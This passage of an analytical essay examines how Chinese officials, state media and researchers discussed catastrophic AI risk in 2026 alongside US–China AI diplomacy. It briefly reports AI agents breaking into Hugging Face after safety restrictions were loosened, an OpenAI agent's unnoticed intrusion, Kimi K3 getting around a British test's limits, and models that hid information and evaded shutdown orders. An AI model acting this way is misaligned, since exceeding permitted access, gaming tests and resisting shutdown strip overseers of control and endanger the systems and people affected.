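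Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. In the Australian case, for example, OpenAI noticed only in August what its agent had done in June, and emailed the Australians on 10 September, according to CCTV. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report for weeks, and Beijing might have found the intruder first. The companies' agreement with Trump provides for internal monitoring and outside reviews, but it is voluntary and not legally binding.

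It is also uncertain whether the channel has opened. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who leads the Asia Society, said on CCTV's programme that he understood it was already working. But on 10 November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still spoke only of an agreement to establish one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow.

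### Shenzhen, and the dialogue planned for November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting American chips abroad. The Straits Times reported that they held hands and embraced briefly but did not settle the dispute over chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The table compares the results with those of earlier meetings.

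| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First government dialogue, on risks and governance |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue, an incident channel and a next round in November |
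| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent; "joint guardrails", according to Trump |

On 20 November Bessent said that the presidents had agreed AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the promise in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much a human must do.

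The second question is harder. Humans took part at every stage of the incident with the merchant ship. An analyst used the chatbot, and commanders prepared to act on the analyst's report. A rule that only requires a human to be involved would have allowed the boarding. An officer who had the time and inclination to check prevented it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure in a war might come to rely on the machine's recommendation. He also said the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, which would leave less time for checking.

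Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on the same day as Bessent's remarks and said of the technology that "it may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by NPR. In Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He might not consider an agreement between two governments globalist, so the statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they leave little room for limits on American companies.

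The Chinese account of the meeting was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He didn't limit this to military decisions. The newspaper's trade expert, He Weiwen, objected to the new chip rule and asked Washington to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* (2026), a Bulgarian article, reported that Trump asked for wider cooperation on AI, farm products and energy.

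When Bessent explained the military agreement, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese writer could quote that statement as evidence that Washington uses safety to justify containment.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. No report of the meeting seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Beijing business magazine Caixin, that the governments should go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would affect DeepSeek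 and Moonshot as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

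## November 2026: the Party journal Qiushi on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". In such an explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to a paraphrase by jacquesthibs on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Because of the journal's rank, the warning might mean that Chinese policy was changing.

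*Qiushi* did not call for slower development, jacquesthibs adds. Amodei and the guest writers who proposed a treaty in the *South China Morning Post* did. The article is at least at level 2 of the scale because it describes a threat to survival. To reach level 4, it would have to propose a measure that binds Chinese developers too, which could be compulsory testing rather than a slowdown.

### Explosion or burst?

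*Qiushi* used the term 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). *Zhineng* means intelligence, and *baofa* can describe a volcano erupting, an epidemic breaking out or an industry suddenly taking off. Some Chinese readers, jacquesthibs reports, take the phrase as the looser "intelligence burst", probably because the ordinary word for a bomb exploding is *baozha* (爆炸).

Chinese writers use both *baozha* and *baofa*. In August 2026 a column on the website Sina Finance, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, used *baozha* for the technical idea, in which automated researchers fit ten years of progress into one year or less. Yang Jianlei (2026), writing in *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, used *baofa* only to say that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, had boomed. But the Chinese abstract of *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses *baozha* in the title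 and *baofa* in the text for "intelligence explosion".

The choice of word matters because an explosion would leave people much less time than a burst. In an explosion, the first new generation of AI might take a year, and each later one half as long as the one before. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds two, every generation would arrive within two years of the start. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity would end this, but people might still have only weeks between one system and a far more capable one. A burst could be a single generation much cleverer than anyone expected. Afterwards, progress might return to its old speed, and researchers could study what they had built.

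The mention of a threat to human survival makes the stronger translation more likely. But a system could form unwanted goals after a sudden jump in ability from any cause, so *Qiushi* may have accepted the danger without accepting the theory that AI will rapidly improve itself.

### Where the wording came from

Chinese officials used this language before the journal did. Prothom Alo, which carried a Reuters report on the subject, dates the first official mention of a future loss of control to September 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was overseeing a new AI safety framework. The regulator published an expanded version a year later.

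| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Regulator's first framework | AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Expanded framework | Before it obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power, AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence |
| After September 2025 | Expert commentary on the regulator's website | Loss of control could threaten human survival and development |
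| January 2026 | The scientist Zeng Yi in *People's Daily* | Haste could lead humanity into a danger from which it cannot recover |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | In an intelligence explosion, AI could form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival |

Official publications had thus described both the sudden leap and the threat to survival before *Qiushi* printed its warning. The phrase about human expectations also closely resembles one in the January interview, Peng Fei and Zeng Yi's dialogue about superintelligence. Zeng said that the real long-term challenge was to align superintelligent AI with "human expectations" (人类期望). He doubted that developers could do this with their present method, which trains a model on people's reactions to its answers.

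Before November, an expert and a scientist had written about survival, but they had less authority than Xi, who had asked for human control without saying what would happen if people lost it. In November, the stronger wording appeared in *Qiushi*, a publication close to the leadership.

The regulator's frameworks are also weaker evidence of alarm than they appear in the table. The 2024 text said only that the scenario could not be ruled out. A government can prepare for an event it considers very unlikely, as it does for a meteorite strike.

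Chinese officials addressed a smaller danger when they turned these principles into rules. In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and repairing the damage, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, alongside faults such as poisoned training data. The phrase probably refers to an agent that exceeds its instructions inside a company's network, rather than a machine that competes with humanity for power. But the same safeguards could help against both, since an agent that nobody can stop in a warehouse would be even harder to stop elsewhere.

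### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how humans should live with machines that begin to think, and how people could ensure safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He wanted officials to watch both the "intrinsic" risks of AI, which come from the technology itself, and the "derivative" risks, which come from its use.

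In the same speech, Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. *Global Times* had made the same complaint about American policy in its editorial on Biden's chip rule. The speech therefore gave writers official language both for warning about runaway AI and for accusing the United States of containment, and they could choose how much of each to use.

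Zhong Yan (2026) used both a week later in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website. Zhong starts with the break-in at Hugging Face, comparing OpenAI's models to an exam candidate who leaves the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. He then retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without any malice, uses up the whole planet to make them. Zhong adds that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a plan its designers never imagined, so checking that each sentence it writes is safe won't show that the whole task is safe.

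Zhong explains the problem clearly and reports disagreement about it fairly. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that the risk is real, but that refusing to develop AI is not the answer.

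Zhong is less convincing about who is to blame. Zhong accuses the European Union of regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation, and the United States of leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and treats the Hugging Face attack as an example of the American failing. But OpenAI had loosened the models' restrictions to find out how good they were at hacking, and a state laboratory might have done the same for the same reason. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test, although China regulates AI differently.

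Zhong asks the world's leading AI companies to be cautious and add guardrails, and wants clear limits on what agents may decide. These requests cover Chinese companies, but the May guidelines already included much the same requests for Chinese developers. In the last sentence, Zhong asks countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security and putting one's own security above that of others. Because Zhong blames Washington and asks little new of Beijing, the article is at level 3, though closer to level 4 than most.

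Other writers drew on different parts of the speech. In *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) open *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* with Xi's questions about thinking machines and safety, then spend much of the article on Chinese achievements. They mention a State Council guideline that calls for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. They also quote the founder of Moore Threads, a Chinese chip company, who wants AI development to rest on "independence and controllability", meaning control over the supply of chips rather than the human control over AI that Xi spoke of.

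### Other articles from the same publisher

*Qiushi* had also published much more competitive articles about AI earlier in 2026. In April it ran a survey about "seizing the commanding heights" of the intelligent era by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), a research team that included members of the journal's economics desk. They wrote that China had entered the first tier of AI development and had reached a critical period. In May, Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research academy for telecommunications, called faster development of AI a strategic question for the country and cited Xi's instructions. Babic and Wong took all their examples of race talk from Americans, but they could have found some in *Qiushi* too.

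Yang's article in *Hongqi Wengao* followed in June. Yang wants to clear away what the article calls a fog of misunderstanding, including panic about machines replacing people and blind faith that algorithms can solve everything. Yang sees AI as a tool that extends human ability, not as "digital life" or another mind, and says it has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. Yang worries that China depends on others for the best training chips and on foreign companies for the main programming frameworks, but hopes the "external blockade" will push Chinese engineers to find better methods than just adding computing power.

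This emphasis is almost the opposite of *Qiushi*'s in November, but the two articles can be reconciled. Zhong's retelling of the paperclip story shows that a machine can pursue a goal very effectively without being conscious or caring about anything, so someone could agree with Yang about what AI is and still fear it. The practical advice still differs. An official who had read only Yang would probably have put the money into chips, while the November warning gives a reason to spend some of it on controlling the AI that runs on them.

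In July, two days before Xi's speech, *Qiushi* had published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, with a title that means "Let technology always be a tool for people". The title can be read as a description of technology, as in Yang's article, or as a demand that it remain a tool, which only makes sense if it might one day stop being one.

### How to recognise a policy signal

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls the November warning the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. But jacquesthibs writes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

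Sheehan's judgement is sound because it is about the outlet as much as the words. *People's Daily*, which also belongs to the Central Committee, went further in one respect in January, when Zeng told its commentator that it was better to slow down a little and make AI safe, and that he wanted an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance. But Zeng was a scientist answering questions in a newspaper, and the same fear carries more official weight in the Party's leading journal of doctrine, even without his advice.

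Americans who plan for an AI disaster have a practical reason to care which reading is right. The Hindustan Times opinion column *China's Jensen Huang Caper* describes a scenario by Jeremie Harris, a physicist and security consultant, in which a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl frightens Trump into phoning Xi to propose that they stop superintelligence together. Xi refuses, either because he doesn't believe in the threat or because he thinks China is winning, so Washington has to monitor China from outside and threaten reprisals. If the *Qiushi* warning reflects what Xi thinks, he does believe in the threat, but he could still refuse because he expects to win.

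A *Qiushi* article's byline and its place in the issue help show how much weight it carries. A speech by Xi carries the most and an outside contributor's article the least, with the editorial department and pen names such as Wen Ping in between. Manoj, who writes the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, described one issue that opened with a speech by Xi about future industries, followed by a text from the journal's editorial department and articles by outside contributors. One contributor, Zhang Jun, was quite critical in his piece on basic research.

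The date is weak evidence of intent, because *Qiushi* appears at the beginning and in the middle of every month, so some issue was bound to come out shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. A journal for Party officials is also not a natural place for a message to Washington. If the editors chose the timing deliberately, they were more likely preparing their own officials for talks in which AI would come up.

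Repetition would be better evidence of high-level backing. The phrase about human control spread quickly after Xi used it in July. If *Qiushi*'s warning about survival has the same backing, it should soon appear in *People's Daily* editorials, ministers' speeches and eventually official plans.

The ministers had not used such language in September. State Security Minister Chen Yixin repeated parts of Xi's July speech, but Thorbecke noted in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that his article "doesn't mention human extinction". World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, lists six threats from the article, including AI that develops faster than the authorities can regulate it and a change in the nature of war. Chen's example of that change was the use of AI against Iran. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concluded that Beijing treats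 AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared mission. In his view, Chen was telling Chinese companies and foreign competitors that China would not give up political security for an international safety agreement.

Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, likewise found China's leaders and technology bosses reserved about runaway AI and thought the Party worried mostly about losing political control. This account describes Chen's article fairly, but it leaves out the two frameworks and gives too little weight to Xi's call for human control. A government can fear both hostile foreigners and uncontrollable machines. If American experts offered to help test a Chinese model, for example, officials would have to choose between the two fears, because Chen's article gives them a reason to refuse and *Qiushi*'s gives them a reason to consider the offer.

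The article can change what people dare to write, even though it commits nobody to anything. A researcher who wants money for work on loss of control can now cite the Party's own journal, and an editor has less reason to cut the word "survival". Zeng had been saying such things since at least 2023, but a scientist without his reputation might have kept quiet.

The most convincing signal would be a rule that holds back Chinese companies. A government that only wants to look responsible can publish warnings without losing anything, but if it delays a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot, it loses money and perhaps some ground to the United States.

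### After the article

Xi did not repeat *Qiushi*'s wording in Shenzhen three days later. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, he used his July formula about human control. Summit statements are usually cautious, and three days is very little time to add new language. But the fact that he did not mention survival fits the view that *Qiushi* had gone further than the leadership was ready to go in public.

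The *Hindustan Times* column says China recently drafted rules that would let it halt exports of open-weight models if necessary, which may be a sign in the other direction. The columnist gives this one sentence and cites no source, so the claim needs confirmation. Such rules would be a real restriction on Chinese developers, most of whom give their models away, and could stop a dangerous model before people abroad had copied it. But Beijing's aim might be to keep its best models from American competitors, much as Washington keeps its best chips from China, rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

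China is also preparing broader legislation on AI. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that research for the legislation was speeding up. Chinese standards already allow developers to hire outsiders to assess a model's safety, but Beijing has not proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent monitors inside companies. A law that required outside tests for loss of control before a model's release would oblige Chinese laboratories to act on the November warning, even if it never mentioned an intelligence explosion.

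## How typical these articles are

*Qiushi* published its warning about human survival in a single article. A few dozen opinion pieces can show that an argument exists, who makes it and which editors will print it, but not how often Chinese writers make it or how many people in China believe it.

How someone finds the articles also affects the result. Replies to an American chip rule will mostly be about chips, so a collection of them exaggerates how much Chinese writers care about containment. Foreigners find English articles more easily than Chinese ones. If ten articles in a random sample of 40 discussed catastrophe, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. The uncertainty is larger for replies to a few famous American acts, because they are not a random sample.

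### Has anybody counted?

Nobody seems to have counted how often Chinese and Hong Kong opinion pages discuss catastrophic AI risk, containment or technological sovereignty. The closest study, Nguyen and Hekman (2022), compared how the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post* portrayed the contest for leadership in AI. It analysed 3,055 news texts, partly by hand and partly with software that searches for listed words and recognises names of people, companies and countries. The two newspapers expressed similar views of AI's potential.

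The study covers news rather than opinion, includes no mainland newspaper, and predates ChatGPT, which made AI risk a common subject. Its method would also work poorly on opinion articles, because a search for "loss of control" can't distinguish an article that mentions the danger once, alongside fraud and unemployment, from one whose writer asks both countries to stop building machines that could escape control.

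CSET's *Contending Frames*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, dealt with this problem in American media by first having people annotate a sample of 10,000 articles for the idea of AI competition. The researchers then wrote search queries for a much larger collection from 2012 to 2020. The same procedure would work for *Global Times*. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares countries' news coverage, takes its categories of danger from a list kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A count of Chinese articles could use that list but would need to add a category for containment.

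An article that does not mention catastrophe may still criticise AI. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, describes Chinese investigations of apps that profile their users and of algorithms that their own engineers barely understand. The best known is a *People Magazine* report on food delivery riders who risked their lives to meet a system's deadlines. Writers who know AI from such reports may think first of an employer's software when they hear that people are losing control.

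### Extinction as news

On 9 September 2026, four days before it attacked Amodei's essay, *Global Times* reported on its Chinese website that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity. The report closely follows Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). It quotes Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. It also quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who said that senior employees were generally more worried.

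The report includes the objection that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their value and attract rules that suit them, and Axios' reply that its reporters had found growing alarm inside the companies over several months. Chinese readers therefore had a fair account of both opinions. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but the headline and the translation of his sentence replace this with "in the future" (将来). The opening paragraph keeps the original timeframe.

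Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, reposted the report the next morning, according to Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026).

On 11 September the Chinese edition of Global Times published a longer feature, which gives the deadline as 2030. Its writer explains alignment, describes how more than 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and cites Coxon's view that the next year or two will be critical. The article also covers Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban developing superintelligence and Republican Senator Ted Cruz's call for guardrails. The writer says that a company that slows down will fall behind its competitors and one that speeds up may lose control of its product, but does not blame Washington's China policy for this dilemma.

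The feature is one of the fullest accounts of catastrophic risk that *Global Times* published that month, and it never mentions chip controls or containment. Someone who read only the paper's commentary would not know the feature existed. The paper's news and opinion pieces differed partly because Coxon had asked for nothing that would hurt China, whereas Amodei wanted tighter chip controls.

However, the paper also chooses which news to report. A Chinese editor can comfortably run a story in which Americans accuse American companies of recklessness, and the feature opens by blaming Coxon's departure on the companies' "bottomless competition" (无底线竞争). The paper's response to a Chinese researcher who made the same accusation against DeepSeek would better show what it is willing to report.

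### English and Chinese editions

Chinese outlets have reason to write differently for foreigners. Cai reported in *Beijing's official messaging needs AI, algorithms to counter Western media* that *People's Daily* gave a full page to experts who wanted more "precise" campaigns against foreign stereotypes of China.

*Global Times* covered the American argument about slowing down in both Chinese and English. Its Chinese feature of 11 September describes a quarrel among American researchers, companies and politicians. Its English articles of 14 and 16 September are mainly about American policy towards China. The feature does not seem to have an English version, so foreign readers may have missed the paper's most detailed explanation of the danger.

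This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Amodei published his essay between the two dates and brought China into the argument himself. Fu Ying's Paris speech of February 2025 gives a better comparison because both versions began as the same remarks. The version for foreigners was milder about both AI and the Americans.

On this small amount of evidence, whether a text discusses catastrophe or containment seems to depend more on whether it is news or commentary than on its language. In February 2026 *China Daily* published Xu's (2026) *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an English news report on a Washington seminar about the second *International AI Safety Report*. In a Chinese essay of 23 September, Zhou Li (2026) describes experiments in which some advanced models hid information and tended to evade shutdown orders, then accuses Washington of using export controls to turn its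 technological lead into hegemony.

### What students and researchers fear

Surveys do not cover newspaper editors. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) report what researchers around the world think.

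| People asked | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,028 students at two elite Beijing universities | April 2024 | Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed |
| 4,260 AI researchers, 8% of them working in China | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | How likely is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | Most said at least 5% |

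The Chinese students were less worried about AI than Americans were. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But both groups ranked AI last among the likely causes of extinction. Corvino and Li's students put it behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, and Americans in another survey put it behind a similar list.

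They were also more open to a slowdown than the commentators who answered Amodei. About 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. An earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs, found that 27% supported a six-month pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 90% wanted compulsory ethics and safety rules for large models that serve the public.

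Corvino and Li recruited the students through online forums open only to members of each university, and paid them small sums through WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. They warn that students who had handed over a WeChat ID might have given answers they thought the authorities would like. That is a fair concern about the students' answers on cooperation with America, which Beijing officially supports. But their greatest worry about AI was surveillance and loss of privacy, which is not an obvious answer for someone trying to please the Chinese state.

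O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and fewer than one in ten completed it. One researcher sorted a tenth of the written answers into categories. The team then revised the categories and coded all 3,718 answers by hand, allowing up to three codes for each. Malicious use was the most common category, at 11%, while alignment and control was a separate category, at 4%. The 3% figure covers all countries together. About 300 of those who named a country worked in China, and all of them answered in English, so they may have had more contact with foreign debates than most Chinese engineers.

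The two surveys of researchers seem to conflict because they asked different questions. Somebody who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the older survey treated researchers as forecasters and hid how uncertain they are. But a question that lets researchers name only one worry doesn't record their others. If only 3% of researchers worldwide name extinction first, it isn't very surprising that Chinese columnists often leave it out. All three surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, and answers may have changed since.

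Surveys of the general public in China provide little information about views on AI catastrophe. For example, in *Cognition and Empowerment*, Yang and Zhang (2024) used Chinese Academy of Social Sciences surveys from 2019 and 2023 that measured how many city dwellers knew about AI and used it. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans.

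Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, doubts that favorable Chinese poll responses about AI simply reflect enthusiasm. In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, she recalls that more than 24 million workers in state companies had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, while other people grew rich from the same reforms. Many Chinese learned to treat every new technology as the last bus, which they had to catch or be left behind for good. Someone who fears for their job and someone who loves chatbots can both tell a pollster that AI is beneficial. Her argument concerns unemployment, but it also applies to larger dangers, because a person who thinks a technology is unstoppable has little reason to tell a pollster that it should stop.

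### The engineers' view

In a mid-September 2026 article that Mint reprinted, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some engineers at China's leading AI laboratories felt the apocalypse in the American warnings was a "first-world problem". They said an existential threat looked distant because their models were still months or more behind the American ones.

Qian told the newspaper that progress is faster in the United States, "so people at U.S. labs may see more dangerous things". She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating how their work affects society. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives some support to her second explanation, since the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety,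 so the concern could have come first.

Trailing American laboratories is a poor reason to feel safe for long. A Chinese laboratory that is three months behind will build something like today's most dangerous American model in about three months, unless chip controls or a lack of money prevent it. The engineers' view makes more sense if they doubt that even the American models are close to threatening humanity, as many American researchers do.

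The *Journal* doesn't say how many engineers it interviewed, and not all of their employers are so relaxed. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, told his staff in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. He also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI makes decisions. That same week in September, China's internet regulator published a new version of its safety framework, which says AI is increasingly capable of deception.

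A large think tank with ties to the Chinese state took a position close to the engineers'. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank accepted that people might lose control of AGI but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

### From print to belief

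Censorship makes it hard to know why a view is missing from these articles. In October 2025, *China Punishes 'Excessively Pessimistic' Social Media Users* in The New York Times reported on a campaign against gloomy posts in general. But *Global Times* published warnings about human extinction without apparent trouble, so even that pessimistic subject is not forbidden. Opposition to particular projects may be more sensitive. China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, thinks local protests against data centres, like those in the United States and Germany, are unlikely in China, where the Party presents AI as its promise to the people.

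Chinese scientists' warnings are also not aimed only at foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects many speeches that they gave in Chinese, at events in China with entirely Chinese audiences. People who only wanted to impress Washington would have had little reason to speak there, though that doesn't prove the speakers were sincere.

Editors can change what readers see even if no writer changes their mind. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 articles submitted to a newspaper treat catastrophe as the main danger. If the editors print a fifth of those and four-fifths of the others, 6 of the 62 printed articles are about catastrophe, or roughly 10%. If the leadership then makes the subject respectable and the editors reverse those rates, the share rises to 24 of 38, or 63%. This kind of change in selection could explain much of the difference between state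 media in mid-September 2026 and after the Washington summit. Writers who know the editors' preferences will also adjust what they submit, which makes the effect larger.

Private conversations aren't filtered by editors, but they have other faults. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a visit to China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control of AI. They went to make the American case, and people who agree to meet foreigners about AI safety are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Craig Mundie's impression that the Chinese worry more than Americans comes from similar meetings.

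A more useful test would be an anonymous survey, in Chinese, of the people who train models at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. It should have separate questions about how likely they think a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen and what they would give up to prevent it, because an engineer who calls the danger distant has addressed only its timing.
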